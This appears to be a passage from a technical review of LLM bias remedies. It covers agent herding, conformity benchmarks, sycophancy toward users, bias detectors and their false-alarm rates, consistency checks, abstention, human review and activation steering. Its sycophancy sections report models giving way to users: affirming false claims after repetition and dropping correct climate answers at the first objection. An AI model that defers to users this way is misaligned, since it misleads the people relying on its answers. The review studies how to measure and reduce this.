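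Average ranks do not show how large the improvements were, and the underlying CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores share a flaw with BBQ's. The ideal is to prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time, which a model choosing at random would also achieve. To guard against this, Raj and colleagues checked accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Their revision methods kept it near the original level, while some competing methods reduced it considerably. But those benchmarks cover school science and everyday cause and effect. They don't test whether a model will still say that the girl failed when the prompt says so, so accuracy on clear BBQ questions remains the better check for overcorrection.

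Some of the procedures would also be safer than others in decisions about real people. A language model has no past interactions to recall, so positive contact prompts lead it to invent one, and an invented anecdote should not influence the assessment of a job applicant. Individuation is safer because it directs the model to the facts in the applicant's file. The prompt should still restrict the model to those facts, since a model told to gather information about someone may invent it.

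## Reducing herding and deference to others' opinions

Unlike stereotypes, which are poor evidence about individuals, other people's opinions are often good evidence. If most of the purchasing officer's team prefers the first bid, several people may have read both bids carefully, or one colleague may have persuaded the others. An ideal remedy would let the model learn from careful readers without copying people who copied each other, but most remedies researchers have tried make the model less responsive to both.

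An opinion in a prompt can come from a majority ("four of five reviewers prefer the first bid"), an authority ("the head of procurement prefers it") or the user ("I prefer it"). A majority's opinion is informative if its members judged independently, and an authority's opinion is informative if that person has a good record on similar questions. A user who asks for an assessment usually wants one that doesn't depend on their own view, though it should still take into account any facts they mention.

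### Harmful flips and corrections

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) measure herding by the flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after seeing other agents' answers. Like any bias score, the flip rate needs a control, and it doesn't measure whether the changes improved the answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. It then sees its peers' answers and may revise its own, either with no further instruction or with an instruction to distrust the group.

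| | No instruction | "Distrust the group" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that become wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong answers that become a different wrong answer | 3 | 1 |
| Flip rate | 25% | 10% |
| Right answers at the end | 70 | 63 |

The instruction cuts the flip rate by 60% and halves the number of harmful flips, but the model ends up with fewer right answers because it misses ten corrections.

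Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, therefore calculate two rates. The harmful rate is the share of right answers that become wrong (6/60, or 10%, without the instruction), and the beneficial rate is the share of wrong answers that become right (16/40, or 40%). They showed four small open models the answers of six scripted peers. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the harmful rate was 15.6% and the beneficial rate 32.7%. Six peers agreeing on a wrong answer raised the harmful rate to 62.9%, while six agreeing on the right answer raised the beneficial rate only to 51.5%.

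The comparison is uneven because the split group already favours the right answer by three votes to one, so changing to six wrong votes is a bigger shift than changing to six right ones. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared the answers models gave alone with those they gave after seeing a group's answers, and found the opposite pattern in 23 larger open models. On MMLU, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of right answers, while a unanimous right group corrected 59.6% of wrong ones. Corrections were also more common than changes from right to wrong on hard science questions and obscure facts.

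### What makes a model follow its peers

Cho and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o-mini, on six sets of factual and opinion questions. In their simplest experiment, they showed the model one peer's answer. The model changed its own answer 3% of the time when the peer agreed with it, 48% when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% when the peer gave the option the model rated least likely. Changes were most common when the model had low confidence in its own answer and high "perceived confidence" in the peer's.

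In this experiment, "perceived confidence" is the probability the model gave to the peer's answer before seeing any peer's response. A model that gives option A 45% and option B 40% needs only a weak hint to switch to B, and switching is reasonable if the peer is at all reliable. Perceived confidence differs from the confidence a peer expresses, which made wrong peers less persuasive in Hussain and Nielbo's tests. They overturned 18.6% of right MMLU answers when they claimed to be certain and 22.8% when they just gave an answer.

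Authority had a modest effect. Cho and colleagues recorded flips in 51% of cases when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had only a high school diploma. Qu and colleagues gave one member of the split group a title such as "team leader", which raised the harmful rate from 15.6% to 20.6%. When they increased the number of titled peers from one to five, models followed those peers about 30 percentage points more often, whether the peers were right or wrong. But all the untitled peers backed the opposite answer, so the titled peers also went from a minority of one to a majority of five, and the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of numbers.

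On factual questions, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 30% of the time on average when each peer gave a reason, compared with 22% when the prompt gave only the number or percentage of peers on each side. On opinion questions, reasons made little difference to this rate. Reasons made the size of the majority matter less. The correlation between changing an answer and the model's net support among its peers was −0.37 when the prompt gave percentages and −0.07 when it gave reasons. This is partly desirable, because a model can check a reason against the question, which it can't do with a head count.

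Herding was stronger when the peers who disagreed with the model were listed before those who agreed. This is another order effect, so a developer can detect it by swapping the two groups.

Short instructions had almost no effect. On difficult factual questions, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 55% whether the prompt included "Please be stubborn", "Please be agreeable" or neither.

### Prompts that encourage independence

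Longer prompts can reduce conformity more. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, to test conformity and two remedies for it. The model answers each question alone and then under four other protocols, in which six scripted agents answer first. The last column shows how many of the answers the model got right alone became wrong when the agents answered first, averaged over the largest models of five families, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

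| Protocol | What the six agents do | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing (the model answers alone) | Baseline |
| Correct guidance | Give the right answer | Not measured |
| Wrong guidance | Give the same wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Trust | Answer several earlier questions correctly, then this one wrongly | 31.3% |
| Doubt | Answer several earlier questions wrongly, then this one correctly | 47.2% |

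For correct guidance, the benchmark instead records how many wrong answers the model corrects. Weng and colleagues treat all the losses in the table as conformity. In the doubt protocol, however, the group's final answer is right, and the model loses points by moving away from it. That looks more like distrust of a group with a bad record. A remedy that only makes a model more suspicious could worsen this error.

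The first remedy, the empowered persona, replaces the standard line "You are a helpful assistant" with a description of an independent thinker. The second, reflection, adds an instruction to double-check the answer. The independence rate is the share of questions the model answers correctly on its own that it still answers correctly under both the trust and doubt protocols. For Llama3-70B, the persona raised this rate from 28.6% to 40.0%, and reflection raised it to 68.5%. For Qwen2-72B, the persona raised it from 57.6% to 68.6%. Reflection barely changed Qwen's rate and increased its losses under the trust protocol from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model often dropped its original answer and sided with the majority.

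The persona also made both models accept fewer *correct* answers from their peers. Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies for this side effect, including single-reply versions of Weng's two remedies. The table shows how much five of the six changed "resistance" and "receptivity" on MMLU, in percentage points. Resistance is the share of right answers that the model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers are right.

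| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate: add a dissenting peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change the answer only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Hussain and Nielbo designed the fourth prompt to avoid favouring either side, but it produced the same trade-off as the others. Reflection helps overall only if cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong occur at least 1.9 times as often as the reverse (15.3/7.9).

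Whether reflection helps depends on how the peers reached their answers. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. A particular agent will be right while the other four are wrong 0.13% of the time (0.8 × 0.2^4), and wrong while the other four are right 8.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.8^4), which is 64 times as often. Reflection would then do much more harm than good. It makes more sense when the peers are likely to share an error, perhaps because they copied one another or read the same faulty document.

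Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that improved both resistance and receptivity, although neither overall gain was statistically significant. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Reasoning changed little on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo drew this distinction after seeing part of the pattern, so it needs confirming on new questions, but it fits Jhang's finding that working through the arithmetic removed a framing effect.

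Step-by-step reasoning worked less well for Qu and colleagues. It cut the harmful rate from 63.9% to 36.5% when every peer gave the same wrong answer, but it also made models less likely to correct their own mistakes. The models had reasoned through the question alone before seeing any peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation. If it was wrong, they tended to stick to it even when every peer gave the right answer.

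### Herding in large groups

In these experiments, the researchers fixed the peers' answers in advance. But when many agents work in sequence, each agent's choice can influence the next, so an option that gains an early lead by chance can extend it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how many others had downloaded each one.

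The 2026 version used 13 models and the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with demographic details and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents belonged to separate "worlds" with different rules:

- *Independent:* 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order, with no information about anyone else's choices.
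- *Weak influence:* in each of eight worlds, 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The titles were still in random order.
- *Strong influence:* eight more worlds of 720 agents also listed the titles from most to least recommended.

This required 12,960 agents per model, or 168,480 in total.

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Divergence shows how far a world's choices moved from the independent ones. If *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of the recommendations in that world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world, then

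*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) ln(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*))

with the sum taken over all the songs. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same rules.

Suppose two songs each get half of the independent recommendations. If song A then gets 80% in one influenced world and 20% in another, the divergence is 0.19 in both worlds and the unpredictability is 0.6, because the winner depends on luck. If song A instead gets 80% in both worlds, the divergence is still 0.19 but the unpredictability is zero. A developer could measure and correct that consistent shift, but not a random one.

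Seeing the counts increased both measures in all 13 models. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Divergence also fell as scores on a general capability index rose, with a rank correlation of −0.55 under weak influence and −0.85 under strong influence. Most of the reasoning models were also among the more capable ones, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning or capability explains the lower divergence.

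Under weak influence, the models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original experiment, and under strong influence it was about four times. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence. These ratios are a rough guide, because the people heard real songs and could sample as many as they liked.

In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, later downloads also matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The models showed no reliable trend of this kind, and their average change under strong influence was close to zero. Even the more capable models, which herded less, did not consistently recover from a bad start, though they might have over a longer run.

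### When following the group helps

Cho and colleagues also found one case where more herding coincided with better results. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini answered 500 difficult questions, saw one another's answers and revised their own. The researchers encouraged herding by describing the peers as holding graduate degrees, showing the peers' reasons and listing peers who disagreed first. All five copies then gave the right answer on 29% of questions, compared with 18% when the researchers chose the format and order at random and did not mention degrees.

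The benefit may have come from the reasons rather than the herding, since the experiment changed both at once. The measure also counts every group that isn't unanimous as wrong. The share of unanimous answers that were right shows how far to trust a group that agrees. It was 54% for the groups with more herding (0.29/0.54) and 32% for the ordinary ones (0.18/0.56). It was 82% (0.23/0.28) when the agents reasoned step by step and never saw one another's answers, though they agreed on only 28% of questions.

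When the researchers discouraged herding, the flip rate on these questions fell from 55% to 36%, but the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 56% to 69%. The agents all revised at the same time, so two agents who disagreed could swap answers and still disagree.

Some herding may be acceptable when a system needs a quick, shared decision on a matter of taste. For factual questions, these results suggest that sharing reasons works better than sharing votes.

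### Choosing what each agent sees

Developers can also control what information agents receive, instead of telling them how to react to it. The researchers did not test the designs below as remedies, so their expected benefit is inferred from comparisons between experimental conditions.

The simplest design is to collect each agent's answer independently and have software combine them. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the group is right only 70% of the time. The gain will be smaller when the agents are copies of one model, because they share many errors.

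Asking agents for independent answers first doesn't help if they can then revise those answers. The models Qu and colleagues tested all answered alone before seeing their peers' answers, but they abandoned most of their correct answers when the peers agreed on a wrong one. The software should therefore keep the original answers. When these conflict, Qu and colleagues recommend checking each one against the evidence instead of following the majority.

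Developers can easily hide popularity counts. In the Music Lab experiment, unpredictability was close to zero in the independent worlds, where agents saw no counts. Early leads had a lasting effect when agents did see them. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, in all 13 models. If users or agents eventually need the counts, developers can hide them until enough agents have chosen that luck matters less. Suppose every agent recommends all four of the songs it reads. After 30 agents, the average song has 2.5 recommendations, and chance typically moves that number by about 1.6, or 63%. After 720 agents, the average is 60, and chance typically moves it by about 8, or 13%.

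Randomising the order of a list should help too, but less. Sorting the songs by popularity raised average divergence by 65% compared with showing the same counts in random order. Shuffling a sorted list might therefore remove about two-fifths of the divergence (1 − 1/1.65 = 0.39). Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four also reduced divergence and unpredictability, but it requires longer prompts.

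A real dissenting view is worth showing to the model when one exists. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, the group overturned 22.8% of right MMLU answers when no one dissented and 15.3% when one dissenter gave the correct answer. Adding a devil's advocate with an invented second wrong answer had no reliable benefit.

### Deference to the user

Removing the user's opinion from a prompt makes it neutral, just as deleting a stray number does. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how much a user's opinion changes the answers of 106 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The prompts asked yes-or-no questions about 20 everyday decisions, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about both options for each decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

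Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Deleting that sentence would remove the effect, although Parikh did not present deletion as a remedy.

Rewording the opinion reduces deference less dependably. Many recent models agree less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question, by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement in 103 of the 106 models, and by an average of 27 points across all 106. Part of this increase is reasonable, since either name *might* be better. But models that resist "right?" still tend to agree when the user states a preference plainly, so they may have learned to resist a particular phrasing.

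Even the neutral question names one option and invites a yes. A more balanced version would ask "Luna or Willow?" in both orders. If the user gives a reason, the rewrite should keep it. For example, "I prefer the second bid because its warranty is longer" could become "The second bid has a longer warranty. Which bid is better value?" These rewrites are also inferred, and none of these studies compared them with the original wording.

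A simpler rewrite turns the user's statement into a question. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and that sycophancy rose with the certainty the user expressed. Converting statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* puts the reduction at 24% across 440 prompt variations, with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

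A developer who can't rewrite messages can add an instruction to the system prompt. One prompt in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model to treat a user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". This is more precise than "don't be sycophantic", the kind of instruction that biased GPT-4.1 against the user in Christian and Mazor's tests. It still needs testing with both users who are right and users who are wrong, because Hussain and Nielbo's carefully balanced instruction also made models reject good answers.

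**Repeated false claims.** Rewriting a single question doesn't help much once a user has argued for several turns. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", 50 times in one conversation. They tested seven models, most from 2024 or earlier. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. Over all 5,000 replies per model, ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.08%, or four replies. In some conversations, the model switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim, so the final answer a user got could depend on when they stopped asking.

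The researchers then took the replies in which a model had affirmed a false statement and gave them to the same model in a new conversation. According to Kelley's *Study*, the university's account of the work, four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected every error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, but four is too few to conclude much about the model. A new conversation is therefore a promising and easy way to check an answer given after a long argument, as long as the new prompt leaves out the argument.

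Newer models also have this weakness, and it can appear without prolonged repetition. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models tested gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

Giving a model better evidence may help more than telling it to stand firm. On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that grounding, which usually means supplying source material for the answer, reduced sycophancy in both single questions and longer conversations. The rate of sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. It was 16.6% for epidemiology and risk factors, but between 1.8% and 5.5% for the other four categories. A clinic that tested only those four could choose a model that seems safe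 but gives poor answers when a patient disputes a risk estimate.

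## Bias detectors, consistency checks and human review as guardrails

An instruction not to defer to the user works only if the model follows it, and a developer can see its effect only in the model's answers. A guardrail runs separately, so the developer can test it on labelled cases and count its mistakes directly.

A guardrail's decision can be binding. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which checks written in ordinary code can overrule a language model's approval, but the model can't overrule the checks. Code can easily enforce a rule such as "no applicant's name in the prompt". It is much worse at recognising a loaded sentence, so most guardrails against bias rely on a second model, a repeated decision, an option to abstain or a person.

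### Flagging and rewriting biased prompts

In a detector pipeline, a separate model reads the prompt before the main model answers. If it finds a likely trigger for bias, the software rewrites the prompt, adds a warning or sends the case elsewhere. The self-adaptive method described earlier uses one model for all these steps. The pipeline also needs a plan for failed rewrites. The system in *Conflicted Records* (2026), which audits generated text for stereotypes, checks proposed edits against a fixed rule and issues a conservative fallback if they fail.

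In *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (AAMAS conference, May 2026), Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues tested whether knowledge of psychology could help models detect cognitive bias. They made three biased versions of each of 937 yes-or-no questions by adding a sentence that favoured the wrong answer, citing the user's own opinion, a recent news article or what everyone else had said. Three models then tried to detect the bias using passages retrieved from Wikipedia articles on cognitive biases.

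The best detector, QwQ, had an F1 score of 1.00 for the majority claim, 0.91 for the news article and 0.12 for the user's opinion. F1 combines the share of true cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors often classified prompts with the user's opinion as unbiased, although these prompts lowered the answering models' accuracy the most. All three detectors used the retrieved psychology passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the passages helped. Each trigger followed a fixed template, so a simple text search could also have found every majority claim.

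QwQ next wrote a warning about the bias, which the researchers placed after the biased prompt. Average accuracy rose for all five answering models, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better than on the original questions. The warning may have given away the answer, because the biasing sentence always favoured the wrong one of two options, so a model that distrusted it could pick the other. The researchers added warnings only to biased prompts, so they did not test how a warning affects answers after a false alarm.

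### False alarms

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are biased, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the rest. It raises 90 correct flags and 180 false ones, so only one flag in three is right. In general, if *p* is the share of prompts that are biased, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of unbiased prompts that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

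| Detector | Biased prompts | Caught | Unbiased prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| Same detector, mostly biased prompts | 75% | 90% | 20% | 93% |
| Stricter threshold | 10% | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| Detector that flags nearly everything | 10% | 100% | 90% | 11% |

The second row uses the mix of prompts in the AAMAS test, where three versions of every question were biased. A detector can score well on such a test and still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. The last row resembles Llama2-7B-Chat, which flagged over 90% of unbiased answers when Yang and colleagues tested it. Its flags would be little better than picking prompts at random.

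Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models also raise many false alarms. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, 50 news articles in which trained annotators had marked passages likely to bias a reader. Given ten worked examples, the models identified the kinds of bias trigger in an article with F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.745 between two annotators. But they flagged negativity bias in 39 articles on average, when only 23 contained it, so at least 16 of the other 27 articles (59%) were falsely flagged. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of at least 35% for authority bias.

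The models seemed to react to surface cues, such as flagging cited experts even when the expert's standing wasn't replacing evidence. QwQ had detected appeals to popularity perfectly in the template, but the average F1 for them in real news was only 0.34, though just seven articles contained one. The models were much worse at locating the biased passages, with a best score of 0.22 against 0.50 between annotators. That is a serious problem for a pipeline that rewrites prompts, because it may edit the wrong sentence. The comparison with people is a little unfair, since the models received one-line definitions and the annotators had a full codebook. The task was also to detect what would bias a human reader, which is not quite the same as detecting what would bias a model.

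The answers a detector is allowed to give also affect its false-alarm rate. In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026), models wrongly flagged 84% of neutral texts written in a style associated with irony. Adding a "benign" option reduced this to 60%. Detectors may also need calibrating for each bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) used 20 labelled examples per bias to find and reverse scores that pointed in the wrong direction, with GPT-5.2 as one of its detectors.

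Commercial safety filters are not a substitute for dedicated bias detectors. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed for harmful content, had an F1 of 0.17 on BBQ. DeBERTa, a much smaller model finetuned to detect bias, reached 0.95. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found that biased replies also got past Google's ShieldGemma filter in multi-turn conversations.

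The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If it triggers a balanced rewrite, as in the CFA Institute's tests, a false alarm uses an extra model call and probably does little harm, but a false alarm that blocks a loan application harms the applicant.

### Rerunning a decision with one detail changed

A consistency check applies the paired test to a live case. The software submits the case as written and again with a different name, credential or wording, and holds back any decision that changes. The check doesn't need a definition of a biased prompt, but it at least doubles the number of model calls.

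Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short cases from ten fields and measured how often their decisions changed after a change to the person's name or race, the prestige of a source or credential, or the wording of the facts. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, each based on about 110 pairs.

| Field | Name or race | Authority | Wording |
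|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| Hiring | 2.7 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Content moderation | 4.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Insurance | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Healthcare | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Lending | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Criminal justice | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Legal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Education | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Customer service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Overall rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 and 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and wording matter more than demographics, but most of the evidence comes from finance. Without finance, the averages for authority and wording fall to 3.9% and 3.3%. Trivial edits, such as changing punctuation or substituting a synonym, flipped about 5% of decisions. Only the two high figures for finance and the one for authority in hiring have 95% intervals entirely above that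 level.

Some of the flips in finance may also be reasonable. In one pair, a "buy" rating comes from JP Morgan's top analyst in one version and from a retail investor's blog in the other. The analyst may well have a better record, so giving both ratings the same weight could mean ignoring evidence.

The low flip rates for names also may not hold on other cases. On cases built from the records of real US defendants, GPT-5.2 changed 7.5% of its decisions when the name or race changed, 14% when the authority changed and 16% when the wording changed. Developers should therefore measure flip rates on their own files.

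In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. An auditor who ran only the gender swap would have blamed gender for changes that came mostly from the model's general instability. The paraphrase should alter about as many words as the swap does, because larger edits change more answers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes another useful control, which replaces a name with one from the same gender and racial group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah.

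The cause of a flip matters less for a guardrail than for an audit, since an unstable medical answer deserves a second look anyway. But random flips add to the review workload. If each swap independently flips 5% of decisions by chance, a check with three swaps will hold back about 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³) even when the model has no bias.

A consistency check also misses shifts in probability that don't change the model's answer. When Yang, Levy and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's odds of classifying the person as a professor rather than a nurse fell by about 39%. Yet its answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did for paraphrases, because the model usually gave its answer a very high probability. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it should compare those as well.

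Free-text answers need a different comparison. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a model rewrite the conversation without the user's stance or identity, gives the rewritten version to a fresh copy of the model, and compares the new reply with the original. The rewrite must remove the stance rather than reverse it, because a reversed stance would introduce a new bias.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested a remedy in which the model only extracts facts and a program makes the decision using a fixed rule. For a loan, the model fills in fields such as credit (good, fair or poor), employment (stable or unstable) and debt (low, medium or high). The program gives two points for good credit and one each for stable employment and low debt, and approves the loan if the total is at least two. There is no field for the applicant's name, so it can affect the outcome only by changing how the model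 fills in the existing fields.

The flip rate fell in seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49%. Kimi-K2.5 went from 5.5% to 0.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 6.0% to 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 1.3%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, possibly because it extracted facts inconsistently. The effect varied as much by domain. Flips disappeared in hiring and roughly halved in finance, but in education they rose from almost zero to 12.2% for authority and 16.3% for wording. The fields extracted for education include a candidate's "fit" with a programme, which is a judgment rather than a fact, so the bias may have moved into the extraction step.

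These figures measure consistency only, so a developer also has to check the rule's decisions against cases with known outcomes.

### Letting the model abstain

A model may avoid some biased decisions by declining to answer, provided someone else handles those cases, but it usually needs an explicit option to decline. When Yang and colleagues added a debiasing phrase to one set of StereoSet questions, Llama2-7B-Chat answered "unknown" 45% of the time if that was a listed option, but declined less than 0.1% of the time if it was not.

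*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions that each contain a trap for one of eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The study compared an ordinary prompt, one that told the model to look for any cognitive bias, and one that named the relevant bias, each with and without the option "I am not sure". The table shows GPT-4's results as numbers of questions, calculated from the paper's percentages.

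| Prompt | Must answer: right | Must answer: wrong | May abstain: right | May abstain: wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 | 137 | 74 | 79 | 52 |
| Look for any bias | 140 | 65 | 62 | 22 | 121 |
| Look for the named bias | 162 | 43 | 115 | 8 | 82 |

The paper's best result for GPT-4 is an error rate of 3.9% and an accuracy of 93.5%, but the accuracy covers only the 123 questions (60%) that GPT-4 answered. Compared with answering every question, abstaining avoided 35 wrong answers but gave up 47 right ones. If a person could resolve all 82 open questions correctly, reviewing them would be worthwhile when a wrong answer costs more than 2.3 times as much as a review (82/35).

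Naming the bias helped greatly, but real users seldom know which one to name. GPT-4o identified the exact bias in 65% of the questions and a parent category or synonym in another 15%. Every question contained a trap, so these figures don't measure how often GPT-4o would report a bias in a question without one.

A developer can instead set the rule for when a model abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) accepts an LLM judge's verdict only if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold calibrated to a chosen level of risk. Otherwise, it retrieves evidence and asks the judge again, then abstains if the judge is still too uncertain. Even with a permitted risk of 20%, the best judge in one difficult test could decide only 53% of cases.

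### Sending cases to a person

Reviewing a case is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $15, a biased decision costs $100, and reviewers correct 60% of the biased decisions they see. A case is then worth reviewing if its chance of bias is above 25% (15/(100 × 0.6)). In the example with 1,000 prompts, the flagged cases are worth reviewing because 33% are biased, but the unflagged ones are not, because only 1.4% are biased (10 of 730). With the detector that flags nearly everything, even the flagged cases would not be worth reviewing.

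Labelled cases make it possible to set the threshold more precisely. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to GPT-6, but the same method would work with a human reviewer. One of its rules accepts a threshold only if

mean difference − 1.645 × SD/√*k* ≥ −2 percentage points

where the difference is the combined system's accuracy minus GPT-6's, SD is its standard deviation across cases and *k* is the number of labelled cases. Increasing *k* from 96 to 384 cut the typical share of cases passed on from 32% to 13%. It also reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from 5.2% to 2.9%. More labels can therefore save review time as well as reduce errors.

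The assumed 60% correction rate may be optimistic. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers work, participants showed little bias without recommendations but mirrored the system's bias when given them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that participants followed the system's advice up to 90% of the time, even when its bias was only moderate.

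*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for recruiters. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, an AI system's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen from them. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813. The highest scores came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. Review can therefore correct part of a system's bias, but the hiring experiment shows that reviewers with little bias of their own can also pick it up from the system.

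*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a similar but small tendency among reviewers of court judgments to rely too much on incorrect AI recommendations. A sensible precaution, which these studies did not test, is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. If a consistency check flagged the case, they should then see both of the model's answers and the detail that changed.

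Reviewers should also check some cases that no guardrail flagged. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two models matched payment records to merchants and sent uncertain or disputed cases for review. Both models wrongly reported "no match" for 46 records, and the system accepted these answers because the models agreed. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 100 unflagged cases would have about a 77% chance of including at least one of the ten biased prompts that the detector missed.

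## Steering and retraining the model itself

A guardrail leaves the model biased, so it has to check every request. A developer who can run or finetune the model can instead try to reduce the bias in the model itself. This makes most sense when simpler remedies have failed, as warnings did for anchoring, or when a program can't remove the trigger from the prompt, as when clues to an applicant's background are scattered through a file. Steering works only on models whose weights are available, such as Llama and Qwen, but some training methods need only a finetuning service, which some companies offer for proprietary models.

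### Activation steering step by step

In their CogBias study, Huang and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write matched pairs of prompts. Huang and colleagues used 214 to 3,000 pairs for each of their four families of bias. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task and mention the same rule of thumb, but one recommends it and the other warns against it. For order effects, one suggests that the first options may deserve more attention, and the other says that order is no guide to quality.
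2. Run every prompt and record the activations at its last token, in each layer. Subtract the average for the warning prompts from the average for the recommending ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction *v*.
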